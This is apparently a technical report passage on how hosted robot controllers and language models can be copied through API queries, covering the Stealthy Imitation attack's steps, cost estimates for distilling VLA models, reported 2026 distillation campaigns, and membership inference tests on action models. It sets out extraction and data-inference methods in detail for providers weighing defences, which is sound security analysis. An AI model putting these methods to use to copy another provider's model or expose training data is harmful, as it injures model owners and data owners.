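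An API is an expert of this kind. It can return an action in a fraction of a second, whereas a person would find it tedious to say how they would have moved the arm for each image. The outsider can run the surrogate on their own robot and query the target on the situations that the surrogate's mistakes lead to.

This advantage can disappear if a single mistake ruins the task, as when the arm drops a glass, because u can then be as large as T and the limit returns to 90. The advantage is also limited because the target may produce poor outputs in situations missing from its training, and the surrogate learns to copy those outputs.

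### Copying a small controller without the robot

The most thorough experiments on copying controllers through queries involve policies trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good behaviour. The survey *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes research on extracting such policies as still limited. In one earlier attack it covers, Chen and colleagues trained the copy on recordings of the target interacting with its environment.

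*Stealthy Imitation* (Zhuang, Nicolae and Fritz, 2024) drops that requirement. Its outsider can send lists of numbers to a controller and read its actions, but has no robot or simulator and doesn't know what the inputs mean. One input might be a joint angle between −3 and 3, and another might be a speed in the hundreds. Random inputs would mostly describe states the real robot never enters.

Zhuang and colleagues expected the controller to respond in simple ways to inputs unlike its training data, and in more complicated ways to realistic ones. The method relies on this difference, which should make the controller's responses to realistic inputs harder for a surrogate to imitate. The team tested this on 600 guessed input distributions. The closer a guess was to the real distribution, the larger the surrogate's error tended to be, with rank correlations between −0.78 and −0.84 across three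 tasks.

The attack starts by guessing that every input has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. It then repeats four steps:

1. Draw at least 100,000 inputs from the current guess and record the target's actions.
2. Train the surrogate to predict those actions.
3. Train another network to distinguish the target's actions from the surrogate's.
4. Give each input a weight r that is large when the target's action is easy to recognise, then compute a new mean and standard deviation from the weighted inputs.

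If s is an input, the new mean is

μ′ = Σ(r × s) / Σr.

For example, suppose the attack tries the values 0, 1 and 2 for one input, and their weights are 1, 1 and 4. The mean moves from 1 to (0 + 1 + 8) / 6 = 1.5, towards 2, the value where the surrogate did worst. At the end, the attack returns to the guess that was hardest to imitate, makes at least another million queries using it and trains a final surrogate from scratch.

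Zhuang and colleagues tested the attack on six simulated tasks. In three, a simple body had to hop, walk or run. In the other three, a Franka Panda robot arm had to reach a point, pick up and place an object, or slide an object to a target. The table gives averages over five runs. The return is the total reward in one attempt at a task. For the arm tasks, the worst possible return counts as 0%.

| Task | Inputs | Outputs | Queries | Share of the target's return |
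|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 11 | 3 | 5 million | 98% |
| Walker2D | 17 | 6 | 10 million | 97% |
| HalfCheetah | 17 | 6 | 50 million | 64% |
| Panda, reach | 12 | 3 | 10 million | 100% |
| Panda, pick and place | 25 | 4 | 30 million | 81% |
| Panda, slide | 24 | 3 | 50 million | 23% |

At 50 queries a second, five million queries take about 28 hours and 50 million take almost 12 days. Training the copy needs little hardware. For the first three tasks, the attack finished within two hours on a single graphics card, while training the original controllers took between 12 hours and two days.

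The results for the arm came from a favourable start, in which Zhuang and colleagues gave the attack the true standard deviation of every input and a mean that was off by three standard deviations. They chose this start because the usual guess happened to be very close already, leaving little to improve. The slide task went badly because the arm acts mainly at the beginning and then waits for the object to arrive, so most of the copied actions had no effect on the result.

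More queries didn't always help. In one version of the pick-and-place test, which reserved one million queries for the final training, the surrogate reached 70% of the target's return with a budget of ten million queries and only 41% with 50 million. The estimated input distribution was equally good in both cases, so the difference probably comes from variation between training runs.

The researchers also tested a defence in which the controller returned a random action whenever an input fell outside the range seen in training. With 50 million queries, the defence reduced the surrogate's return from 98% to 0% of the target's on Hopper, from 101% to 7% on Walker2D and from 47% to 4% on HalfCheetah. They argue that refusing such inputs would be worse, because the outsider could learn from each refusal where the valid range ends.

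This defence carries a risk on a physical robot. Zhuang and colleagues point out that valid queries still get correct answers, but a worn sensor or an unusual posture could push an honest customer's reading out of range, and the random motor command returned could damage something. The defence also does little against a customer who owns the same kind of robot and can record its real inputs. When the researchers drew queries from a distribution fitted to the real inputs, ordinary supervised learning was enough to copy the controllers.

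### From small controllers to VLA models

Zhuang and colleagues excluded controllers that take images, because the range of pixel values is already known. An outsider who wants to copy a VLA model can get suitable images from any camera pointed at a workbench. However, the surrogate has to learn a far more complicated function than those of the three-layer networks that Zhuang and colleagues tested.

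There is no published measurement of how many queries it would take to copy a robot controller. *SoK* (Gong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reviews 96 papers, in a collection last updated in June 2026, on the security and privacy of robots that use large models. It covers membership inference, hidden triggers planted during training and physical patches that mislead a robot's camera, but its risk categories don't include model extraction. That omission is weak evidence that nobody has copied a controller this way, since a company that copied a rival's model would have little reason to publish it.

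### What 100 robot-hours would cost

Suppose an outsider runs the example arm on the API for 100 hours and trains a surrogate on the answers. At 3,600 queries an hour, that gives:

- 360,000 queries
- 126 million numbers
- about half a gigabyte of answers
- 1,200 attempts, if each takes five minutes

The total cost is

queries × price per query + robot-hours × cost per hour + training + testing.

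If each query cost one cent, and the robot and someone to reset the scene cost $50 an hour, the outsider would pay $3,600 for the queries and $5,000 for the robot time. With ten robots, the recording would take ten hours. These prices are invented, and using the service's real price could change the estimate a lot.

Many of the 360,000 answers add little information, because images taken one second apart often show nearly the same scene. The answers also cover only the tasks the outsider tried. Recording 10,000 hours, roughly the amount of data used to train Physical Intelligence's published base models, would take 36 million queries. At the invented prices, it would cost $360,000 in fees and $500,000 in robot time.

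Input text for a language model costs almost nothing to produce, which helped make the distillation campaigns of 2026 possible. Inputs for a robot are harder to obtain, and an outsider can get them from three main sources.

| Source of inputs | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A real robot | The images match those the surrogate will see, and the outsider can record its mistakes | Needs equipment, supervision and time to reset the scene |
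| A simulator | Many attempts can run at once, and resets are free | The target may respond poorly to artificial images, and the surrogate may fail on a real robot |
| A public dataset | Needs no robot | Shows only the states somebody happened to record, often with a different robot |

Public datasets don't show the results of the surrogate's own actions, though they look like the cheapest option. The outsider can ask what the target would do in a recorded scene, but can't see the scene that would have followed. The Bridge recordings didn't fix the poor performance of Jia's student model, which suggests that such data may not be enough. That student also learned from the teacher's hidden states, which are more informative than the motor commands an API returns.

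Training the student on data from the setting where it would be used did work. Jia recorded 324 successful attempts by the teacher in the simulator, a total of 38,880 images with their actions, and used them for half of the student's further training. The student then succeeded in 18 of 36 new trials, compared with 17 for the teacher. After the same amount of further training without these recordings, the student still had no successes.

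Collecting 38,880 answers at the example arm's rate would take less than 11 hours. This is a rough guide to how long the last stage of copying one simulated task would take, and only for a student that already shares most of the teacher's weights. The recordings covered the right states, contained only successes and came from the teacher itself, and the experiment doesn't separate how much each of these helped. Jia didn't test asking the teacher about states the student had reached.

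### Does copying a large model pay?

Amir, Flageat and Prorok (2025) argue in *Remotely Detectable Robot Policy Watermarking* that copying a robot controller often isn't worthwhile. Companies train large robot models on huge private datasets covering many robots and tasks. An outsider with one or a few robots, or an API, may not be able to collect enough responses to reproduce everything the model learned, especially if the provider limits queries or charges for them. The copy will usually also perform worse than the original, which makes it less valuable.

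The researchers give no cost figures. They make the argument while defending their watermark, a hidden signal in a robot's movements that distillation might remove, and they accept that distillation could work under the right conditions.

Jia's experiment supports the first part of their argument. The original compression ran for 300,000 training steps with 128 examples each, or 38.4 million examples counting repeats, and still produced a student that couldn't do the task. An outsider would not have had access to the teacher's layers and hidden states.

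The second part is less certain. After the additional training, Jia's student matched the teacher on one task, so a loss of performance isn't inevitable. Jia also cites a study in which pruning, or removing parts of a robot model, reduced its success rate to zero. Training on recorded demonstrations restored much of its ability, and practice in the environment where it would be used restored the rest.

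The argument is strongest for a rival who wants a general model. The cost of copying depends on the number of tasks copied, and a factory that only needs an arm to pack one kind of box can ignore everything else the target model can do.

Starting from an open model related to the target, such as π0.5, lowers the cost further, because the surrogate only has to learn from the API's answers how the target differs from that model. This should often be possible. According to *A Watermark for Vision-Language-Action and World Action Models* (2026), companies usually deploy private versions of a base model that they have adapted with their own demonstrations and customer data.

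On the other hand, an open model related to the hosted one can make copying unnecessary. A customer who uploaded demonstrations to fine-tune the hosted model can use the same demonstrations to fine-tune the open one. The API's answers are then useful only if they improve the open model further. Few customers have a reason to copy a hosted model that is only slightly better than the open one, but a provider with a large lead has more to lose from copying.

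### The scaling that turns outputs into movements

A surrogate also needs to produce commands that the robot will interpret correctly. Many action models work with scaled numbers, which software converts into physical units using statistics from the training data. Tai (2026), in *Same Weights, Different Robot*, writes a common form of this conversion as

command = low + z × (high − low),

where z is the model's output for one joint or direction, and low and high are the 1st and 99th percentiles of that command in the training data.

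If z is 0.75 and the percentiles are −0.10 and 0.10 radians, the command is 0.05 radians, or about 3 degrees. With the same weights and the same z, percentiles of −0.20 and 0.30 radians from another dataset give a command of 0.175 radians, or about 10 degrees.

Tai tested the effect by replaying recorded demonstrations in LIBERO, a set of simulated robot tasks. In one group, all 28 demonstrations succeeded with the correct percentiles, but only two did with percentiles from a related dataset. In three other groups, the wrong percentiles reduced success from 100% to between 0% and 4%. These were fixed recordings, so the arm's movements could not be adjusted in response to the scene. A running model might recover from a small error in scale.

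The control software also needs the correct settings for whether a command means a new position or a change from the current one, how many commands to send per second, how the camera images were cropped and what value closes the gripper. Jia's simulated arm treated the gripper command as either open or closed, with a threshold of 0.75 chosen for the Octo models. A surrogate with perfect outputs would fail if the software used the wrong threshold.

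Keeping these settings secret gives little protection against a customer. If the API returns commands in physical units, the customer can calculate new percentiles from the recorded answers and train the surrogate with them. If it returns scaled numbers, the customer needs the provider's percentiles to operate the robot, so the provider has to supply them or include them in its software. Secrecy is more useful against someone who obtains only leaked weights or a log of answers.

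### Measuring the cost for a particular service

Nobody has published how many queries it takes to copy a VLA model, so a provider has to measure this. The provider can choose one commercially important task and try to copy its own model's performance on that task, using only what a customer receives.

The provider should start the comparison by fine-tuning an open model on demonstrations a customer would have, without any answers from the API. It can then train further versions with answers from 10, 30 and 100 robot-hours and test each version on the task from the same starting positions. If the success rate barely rises above the first version's, the answers add little. If it approaches the target's after ten hours, 36,000 queries are enough to copy the controller on that task, and a limit of 100,000 queries per customer wouldn't prevent it.

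A few dozen trials can reveal a complete failure but can't measure small differences. No successes in 24 trials is consistent with a true success rate of up to about 12%. With 18 successes in 36 trials, the true rate could plausibly be between 34% and 66%. A provider that wants to know whether a surrogate performs at 80% or 90% of the target's level will need several hundred trials of each model.

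## Judging how far language models have been copied

The largest known attempts to copy models through an API have targeted language models. American developers say that Chinese companies collected millions of answers from Claude, GPT and Gemini and trained their own models on them. Experiments show that such training can pass on a style, a narrow skill or a way of working through problems. Nobody has published a measurement of how much the accused companies gained from it, and estimates of its role range from a useful supplement to the core of their strategy.

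### What the developers reported in February 2026

Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* quotes accusations that OpenAI and Google made on 12 February. In a letter to a US House of Representatives committee, OpenAI accused the Chinese developer DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride" on American models. It said Chinese companies had moved from collecting worked reasoning to longer processes that also generate synthetic data, clean it and use it to train a model's preferences. Google described one campaign of more than 100,000 prompts that aimed to reproduce Gemini's reasoning in languages other than English.

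Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gave the most detailed account eleven days later. Anthropic counted more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and attributed them to three companies.

| Company | Exchanges | Share | What it was after, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | 79% | Agentic coding, tool use |
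| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | 21% | Agentic reasoning, tool use, coding, data analysis, computer use, vision |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | 1% | Reasoning, grading of answers, inoffensive replies to politically sensitive questions |

An agentic model carries out a multi-step task by itself and calls tools along the way, much as a robot planner does.

All these figures come from the accusers. The operators concealed who they were. Anthropic says it identified each company with high confidence from request metadata and other technical traces, but it didn't publish the records, so outsiders can't check the count or the attribution.

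### Larger numbers and newer models

Anthropic followed up in September with Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report on activity it had disrupted since December 2025. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) lists the new counts:

- Alibaba: over 151 million exchanges from May to July 2026
- Moonshot: over 23 million in the same three months
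- DeepSeek: over 12.1 million in 14 days in July
- Zhipu, also known as Z.ai: over 3.4 million in 17 days in June and July
- Xiaomi: over 400,000 in 20 days in March and April

The periods differ too much for a ranking. Still, DeepSeek's exchanges over two weeks in July were about 80 times as numerous as those Anthropic had attributed to it in February, so any assessment based on the February figures needs updating.

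Some of this traffic had uses besides training. The Insider's *Anthropic обнаружила 5380 фиктивных аккаунтов*, citing Bloomberg, reports Anthropic's claim that Moonshot forwarded nearly 300,000 requests from users of its chatbot, Kimi, to Claude and passed off the answers as Kimi's. Anthropic believes that Moonshot later trained Kimi on those answers.

The dispute grew after Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July. According to The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3*, K3 was the largest open language model at the time, with 2.8 trillion parameters, and beat Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on several benchmarks. Michael Kratsios, director of the White House's science and technology office, said the government had information that Moonshot had distilled Claude Fable 5, a stronger Anthropic model, to build K3.

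The public evidence is suggestive at best. K3 sometimes identifies itself as Claude, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, found that it does so in a significant share of answers. K3's training data therefore probably included text written by Claude. But that text could have come from the web, and K3's use of the name doesn't show which abilities it gained from Claude. Shen (2026) reported in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* that researchers objected to the lack of evidence, and that some of them pointed to K3's technical innovations instead.

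Three US agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, backed the accusation in September in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). They named six companies and listed the models that several of those companies had queried. The list for DeepSeek can't be right as printed. The agencies claim that DeepSeek used GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models, but GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and Sonnet 4.5 in September. The agencies may have meant the later versions of R1 and V3 that DeepSeek released.

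The agencies also accuse Z.ai of distilling billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 by mid-2026 to develop written reasoning. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) doesn't connect this to GLM-5.3, the Z.ai model that drew attention for its cybersecurity scores. Z.ai reported that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on a test of finding software flaws, just above the 83.8% it gave for Anthropic's restricted Mythos 5. On turning flaws into working attacks, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% and Mythos 5 scored 78.0%. The Standard's *China's Z.ai says new model nears Anthropic's Mythos 5 in cyber-defence tests* notes that nobody had independently verified these results. The uneven results could come from copying one skill better than the other, or equally from training harder on one of them.

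### How the accused and China responded

The companies have said little. None of the three accused in February had replied when Latent Space summarised the affair, and Alibaba didn't answer a request for comment in June (Chen and Zhang, 2026, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*). Moonshot has since rejected the claim about K3 and credits changes to the model's architecture (The Insider, *Китайские власти пообещали ответные меры на угрозы США наказать разработчиков Kimi K3*). Z.ai attributes GLM-5.3's gains to further training of GLM-5.2's base model on longer and more varied tasks.

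China's commerce ministry said in July that the accusations had no factual or legal basis and that many American companies had distilled Chinese models, according to The News International's *China vs US tech rivalry escalates as Beijing accuses Washington*. In a September reply, it called distillation a neutral and common technique, accused Washington of double standards and threatened countermeasures, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) relays a claim of copying in the other direction, that Thinking Machines, an American company, used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to generate early training data.

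Critics in the West have similarly complained of double standards. Computer Weekly points out that Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over pirated books in its own training data. These arguments bear on whether the copying was fair, but they don't help a provider estimate how much a rival can gain from an API.

### How many tokens are in 16 million exchanges?

Language models learn from tokens, but Anthropic didn't publish a token count. Nathan Lambert, who worked on the open language model Olmo 3, estimated one in *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, published on Interconnects the same day as Anthropic's post. He assumed 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, which gives roughly 150 to 400 billion tokens for MiniMax and Moonshot together.

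That assumption may be too high for counting useful training text. In agentic coding, the customer's software usually resends the whole history of the task with each request. An exchange can therefore contain thousands of tokens that the copier already has and only a short new reply from Claude. The table below adds a lower assumption of 1,000 new tokens per exchange.

It compares the totals with the amounts of data used in two stages of training. In pretraining, the long first stage, a model learns from trillions of tokens of general text. DeepSeek reported 14.8 trillion tokens for V3. Supervised fine-tuning comes later and uses far fewer examples to teach the model how to answer. Lambert gives 20 billion tokens for Olmo 3's fine-tuning set and says ten times as many would have been reasonable.

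| Tokens per exchange | Total for 16 million | Compared with Olmo 3's fine-tuning set | Compared with DeepSeek-V3's pretraining data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 16 billion | 0.8 times | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 160 billion | 8 times | 1.1% |
| 25,000 | 400 billion | 20 times | 2.7% |

The February campaigns could have supplied one or more complete fine-tuning sets, but only a small fraction of a pretraining corpus. At an assumed $15 per million tokens, the text would have cost between $240,000 and $6 million. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges total less than four billion tokens, even at 25,000 tokens per exchange.

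Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would contain 151 billion tokens at 1,000 tokens each, but 1.5 to 3.8 trillion at Lambert's rates. The higher estimate is between a tenth and a quarter of the size of V3's pretraining data. We don't know how much of this was repeated input, so we can't tell whether Alibaba obtained a large fine-tuning set or something closer to a pretraining corpus.

The counts could also miss some of the copying. Tom's Hardware reports that developers have bought logs of conversations between American models and other people's customers, which an operator will overlook if it counts only the copier's own queries. But the counts could also include exchanges that were never used for training, since the three US agencies say MiniMax used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, for ordinary software development.

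### What a model can learn from another model's text

None of the accusers claims that anyone recovered the weights of Claude, GPT or Gemini. The copier has only text, and trains the student to predict it one token at a time. If x is a prompt and y₁, …, yₙ are the tokens of the recorded answer, the student q adjusts its weights to reduce

L = −Σₜ log q(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁).

A token adds 0.69 to this sum if the student gave it a probability of 0.5, but only 0.11 if the student gave it 0.9. The student therefore improves by making each recorded token more likely.

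Lambert points out that this differs from distillation in its original, technical sense, in which the student learns the teacher's probabilities for every possible token. Suppose a planner assigns a 60% probability to sending the robot left round a table and 40% to sending it right. The probabilities would give the student both options at once, but a single text answer would contain only "left", and the copier would have to repeat the query many times to discover the split.

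Format and style are the easiest things to learn because every answer demonstrates them, while a given fact appears in only a few. For *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande and colleagues trained open models of up to 13 billion parameters on as many as 150 million tokens of answers, mostly from ChatGPT. Human raters judged about 70% of the copies' answers to be as good as ChatGPT's or better. But training on general conversations mainly taught the copies ChatGPT's style, and it closed little or none of the gap between the open models and ChatGPT on tests of knowledge, coding and reasoning.

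Although broad imitation was weak in the same experiments, imitating a narrow skill worked, which is a concern for providers. When the researchers trained a model on ChatGPT's answers to one kind of factual question, the model got better at that kind of question.

Two results from 2025 changed the assessment of how far reasoning can be copied. Models had begun to write long worked solutions before answering, and these make much better training material than bare answers. An answer such as "204" gives the student model only a token or two to learn from, while a worked solution may contain thousands. Each line of the solution also follows from the lines just above it, so the student model can learn many small steps instead of one large one.

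DeepSeek trained smaller open models on 800,000 examples, most of them worked solutions from its R1 model. One of these, with 32 billion parameters, scored 72.6% on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition. The same base model scored only 47% when DeepSeek instead trained it by reinforcement learning on practice problems. Because DeepSeek owned R1 and could read all its reasoning, the 72.6% score is a rough upper limit on what an outsider might achieve.

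The other result did come from an API. In a project called s1, Muennighoff and colleagues collected a Gemini model's reasoning on about 59,000 questions and selected 1,000 of them for training. On a small test of 30 AIME problems, their 32-billion-parameter student improved from 8 correct answers to 15. A thousand examples can't teach much mathematics, so the student must have learned most of what it needed in pretraining and learned from Gemini how to use it. Even so, 59,000 queries are far fewer than the 16 million exchanges with Claude, so a cap on queries would have to be very low to protect a narrow skill.

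Google later stopped showing Gemini's full reasoning, and Lambert thinks the reason was probably fear of distillation. Anthropic says DeepSeek prompted Claude to explain finished answers step by step. An explanation written afterwards may not match how the model reached its answer, but it can still be good training text if the steps are sound.

### Where copying text runs out

Like a copied robot controller, a student model trained only on a teacher model's answers gets no training on what follows its own mistakes. It helps to have the student produce its own answers and then use the teacher's feedback on them. In 2025, Alibaba's Qwen team reported that an eight-billion-parameter model scored 55.0% on the AIME after learning from recorded teacher answers. It reached 74.4% after a further stage in which it wrote its own answers and the teacher supplied token probabilities for them. This stage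 took about a tenth of the computing time of reinforcement learning.

Most APIs don't return the probabilities that this method needs. Researchers at Microsoft have since found a substitute that uses only the teacher's text. They train a second network to distinguish the teacher's answers from the student's, and reward the student when that network fails. Someone copying a model without access to its probabilities may therefore get some of the same benefit, though this takes more training.

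Reinforcement learning limits copying more firmly, because the model being trained has to produce its own attempts and another model's answers can't replace them. Lambert notes that generating these attempts takes most of the computing. Another model can still help in smaller ways. Anthropic found copiers using Claude to write new practice tasks and grade answers, but a copier still needs chips and engineers to run the training.

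Copied text can also make a student model worse, and Lambert writes that researchers have seen many cases in which a particular teacher's output unexpectedly did so. Even with API access, a copier has to do research to find out which answers help and how to mix them with other data.

### Did the copying matter?

Lambert thinks distillation mattered somewhat but wasn't a crucial factor in what the Chinese models could do. He judged DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges too few to make a noticeable difference to its next model, but thought the amounts he estimated for MiniMax and Moonshot could "meaningfully improve" the later stages of training. In his view, the benefit is large where a company has no training process of its own for a skill, and small elsewhere. He also sees distillation as a way to buy computing power, which suits companies that can't get enough chips.

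The NSA, CISA and FBI make the strongest opposing case in their advisory, where they describe distillation as "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' strategy. They base this on the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, which covered four families of American models over almost two years and included systems for checking answer quality. They also call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of distilled data. DeepSeek itself reported that the figure excludes earlier research and experiments. Anthropic likewise claims that the companies' advances depend "in significant part" on American models. It adds that when it released a new Claude model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

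This shows that the companies valued the answers. MiniMax would hardly have switched so quickly if it thought they were worthless. But a company's effort is a poor measure of how much it gains, especially when the data is cheap. If the text in the February campaigns cost a few million dollars at most, a large developer could afford to buy it even for a modest improvement in its model.

The September figures weaken Lambert's case more than the agencies' reasoning does. He was writing about 16 million exchanges, and Anthropic has since reported more than ten times as many. His argument about DeepSeek relied on a small number that is no longer accurate. His points about reinforcement learning and unhelpful data are still valid because they don't depend on the count.

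Only the accused companies could settle the matter, by training the same model twice, once with the copied answers and once without. Anthropic's newer defences may provide a rougher test, since they left copiers with far less data, according to early results it reported in October 2026. If the agencies are right, Chinese models should then fall further behind, although other changes over the same months would make the result harder to interpret.

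Providers can act before they know how far language models have been copied. Experiments already show that a competent developer can give a good base model a narrow skill by training it on a few thousand well-chosen answers. Copying a wider range of abilities depends more on the copier's own data, chips and staff. A distilled model can also overtake the original. Lambert recalls that Anthropic's mid-sized Claude Sonnet was once ahead of the larger Opus, which he attributes largely to distillation from Opus inside the company.

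### What carries over to robots

A planner model is exposed in the same way as Claude or Gemini, because it returns text that a copier can train on with the methods above. To copy a narrow skill such as pointing at objects, a rival could photograph a few thousand workbenches, ask the planner for the position of each tool and train its own model on the replies. Lists of steps and tool calls are more useful to a copier because they show how the planner breaks up a task.

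Providers of models that can reason before answering, such as Gemini Robotics ER 2, should separately check whether the API returns that reasoning in full, as a summary or not at all. Full reasoning would give a copier the kind of training data that made 1,000 examples enough for s1.

A query to an action model reveals less than a query to a language model. The example arm's 350 numbers specify how to move but include no written reasoning, so they offer no obvious equivalent to the worked solutions that help in copying language models. The exception is a model that generates a written subtask, such as "pick up the plate", before it computes the movement. Physical Intelligence's π0.5 does this, and a service that returned the subtask along with the commands would make copying easier.

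Each query also needs a realistic image, but the number of queries is not the main obstacle. At 3,600 queries an hour, the example arm would take about 4,400 hours to send 16 million. Ten arms running day and night would send about 864,000 a day, matching the rate of DeepSeek's July campaign. At the invented prices used earlier, the 16 million queries would cost roughly $380,000.

Varied queries are much harder to produce than a large number of queries, since ten robot arms at ten benches would send millions of pictures of the same ten benches. A provider estimating how much a customer could have copied should look at how many different scenes and tasks the customer has sent, because the number of queries alone is a poor measure.

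## Testing whether a demonstration was in the training data

An outsider with a recording of a robot demonstration can sometimes find out whether an action model was trained on it. Comparing the model's commands with the recorded ones was enough for three VLA models fine-tuned on small simulated datasets. Such tests usually reveal much less about the training data of language models. Nobody appears to have published a test of a large hosted action model, so the evidence applies mainly to models fine-tuned on a few hundred demonstrations.

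### Scoring a step or a whole demonstration

Peng, Li and colleagues (2026) describe *Membership Inference Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models* as the first systematic study of the question. Their single-step test checks whether one moment of a recording, consisting of the camera image o, the instruction ℓ and the recorded command a, was in the training data. Their whole-demonstration test does the same for a complete recording of T moments. Since a developer may have used only part of a recording, they count it as a member if at least a chosen share of its moments were in the training data.

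Each test computes a score for a demonstration and classifies it as a member of the training data if the score passes a threshold. A model is trained to reproduce its demonstrations, so it should reproduce them better than similar recordings it was not trained on.

The oldest kind of score uses likelihood. If the recorded command consists of the tokens z₁, …, z_K, the score is their average log-probability:

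s = (1/K) Σₖ log p(zₖ | z₁, …, zₖ₋₁, o, ℓ)

This test requires an API that returns probabilities for tokens the customer supplies, as well as for those the model generates. *Window-based Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Large Language Models* (Chen, Du and colleagues, 2026) points out that vLLM, a common program for running language models on servers, has a setting that returns probabilities for supplied tokens. A provider should check that it is off. A related confidence score averages the log-probability of the model's top choice at each position, so it doesn't require the recorded command.

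Action error needs no probabilities. If â is the command the model returns, the score is

s = −Σᵢ |âᵢ − aᵢ|.

Suppose the recorded values for three joints are 0.12, −0.20 and 0.01, and the model returns 0.10, −0.20 and 0.05. The score is −0.06. For a whole demonstration, the tester averages the scores of all its steps.

The last two scores look only at how the model's commands change from one recorded image to the next:

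smoothness = −(1/(T − 1)) Σₜ ‖âₜ − âₜ₋₁‖

curvature = −(1/(T − 2)) Σₜ ‖âₜ − 2âₜ₋₁ + âₜ₋₂‖

The double bars stand for the length of a vector. If the model returns 1, 2, 3 and 4 for a single joint, the smoothness is −1 and the curvature is 0. The commands 1, 3, 2 and 4 start and end at the same values, but their smoothness is −1.67 and their curvature is −3. Peng and colleagues expected a model to move more steadily through recordings it had trained on.

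| Score | Images and instruction | Recorded commands | Token probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | Needed | Needed | Needed |
| Confidence | Needed | – | Needed |
| Action error | Needed | Needed | – |
| Smoothness or curvature | Needed | – | – |

Someone with only the robot's camera footage could therefore try the last two, unless the model also requires joint positions as input.

### Results on three action models

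Peng and colleagues tested OpenVLA, an open model that returns commands as tokens, along with π0-FAST and π0.5. They fine-tuned each model on half of the demonstrations in each of four LIBERO sets and kept the other half as non-members. They trained OpenVLA on 190 to 226 demonstrations at a time. The single-step tests used 10,000 steps from each half, and the whole-demonstration tests used 100 demonstrations from each half.

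They report two measures. The first, AUC, is the probability that a random member scores higher than a random non-member, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The second is the share of members found when the threshold is set to wrongly flag a fixed share of non-members, such as 1%. The table gives both for single steps, averaged over the four sets, with the share found at 1% false positives after each AUC.

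| Single-step score | OpenVLA | π0-FAST | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 0.81 (16%) | 1.00 (99.8%) | 0.88 (25%) |
| Confidence | 0.84 (20%) | 0.68 (11%) | – |
| Action error | 0.92 (70%) | 0.97 (73%) | 0.93 (33%) |

π0.5 has no token probabilities, so its likelihood row uses the flow-matching training loss, which a customer can't compute from the returned commands. Only the action-error row describes what an ordinary customer of a robot API could do.

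That row also shows why AUC is a poor guide to whether the test can reliably identify a particular demonstration as training data. OpenVLA and π0.5 have almost the same AUC, but at a 1% false positive rate the test found twice as many members on OpenVLA as on π0.5. At 0.1%, it found 58% of members on OpenVLA, 29% on π0-FAST and 6% on π0.5. AUC counts performance at every threshold, including those that wrongly flag half of all non-members.

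The tester may also need the original wording of the instruction. When the researchers replaced it with a generic question about what the robot should do, the confidence score identified OpenVLA's training demonstrations no better than chance. They didn't repeat this check for action error. A developer that rewrites its instructions before training could unintentionally weaken a data owner's test.

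Whole demonstrations are easier to identify because small differences add up over many steps:

| Whole-demonstration score (average AUC) | OpenVLA | π0-FAST | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action error | 1.00 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Smoothness | 0.999 | 0.61 | 0.57 |
| Curvature | 0.999 | 0.72 | 0.64 |

On OpenVLA, the model's commands separated the two groups almost perfectly, without the recorded ones for comparison. The smoothness score was weak on π0-FAST and π0.5, and Peng and colleagues don't explain the difference. Those two models may move smoothly even on unfamiliar recordings because they generate whole chunks of commands, while OpenVLA chooses each command separately. A provider shouldn't assume that its model will behave like OpenVLA or like the other two.

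The sample had only 100 non-members, so one false alarm is a rate of 1%, and even zero false alarms would be consistent with a true rate of up to about 3%. The 10,000 single steps are also less varied than 10,000 independent steps would be, because they come from a couple of hundred recordings in which neighbouring images look alike.

### The effect of repeated training

The researchers ran the action-error test at several points during OpenVLA's fine-tuning on one of the four sets. The test had an AUC of 0.505 before fine-tuning, 0.80 after 1,000 training steps and 0.91 after 3,000. It then levelled off between 0.92 and 0.93.

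Each training step used 128 examples, and the set had 216 demonstrations. If a demonstration contains about 150 moments, training had used each moment about four times after 1,000 steps and about a hundred times by the end, at 25,000 steps. Much of the leak therefore appeared early. Stopping at 1,000 steps would also have lowered the robot's success rate to 60%, compared with about 70% later in training. Adding noise to the commands has a similar effect on performance.

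Finer action tokens weakened the likelihood test but not the action-error test. When the researchers increased the number of intervals for each command from 64 to 512, the likelihood test's AUC fell from 0.91 to 0.76. The action-error test's AUC stayed between 0.90 and 0.93 because the robot still received nearly the same movement commands. A provider that measured only likelihood might wrongly conclude that finer tokens had fixed the leak.

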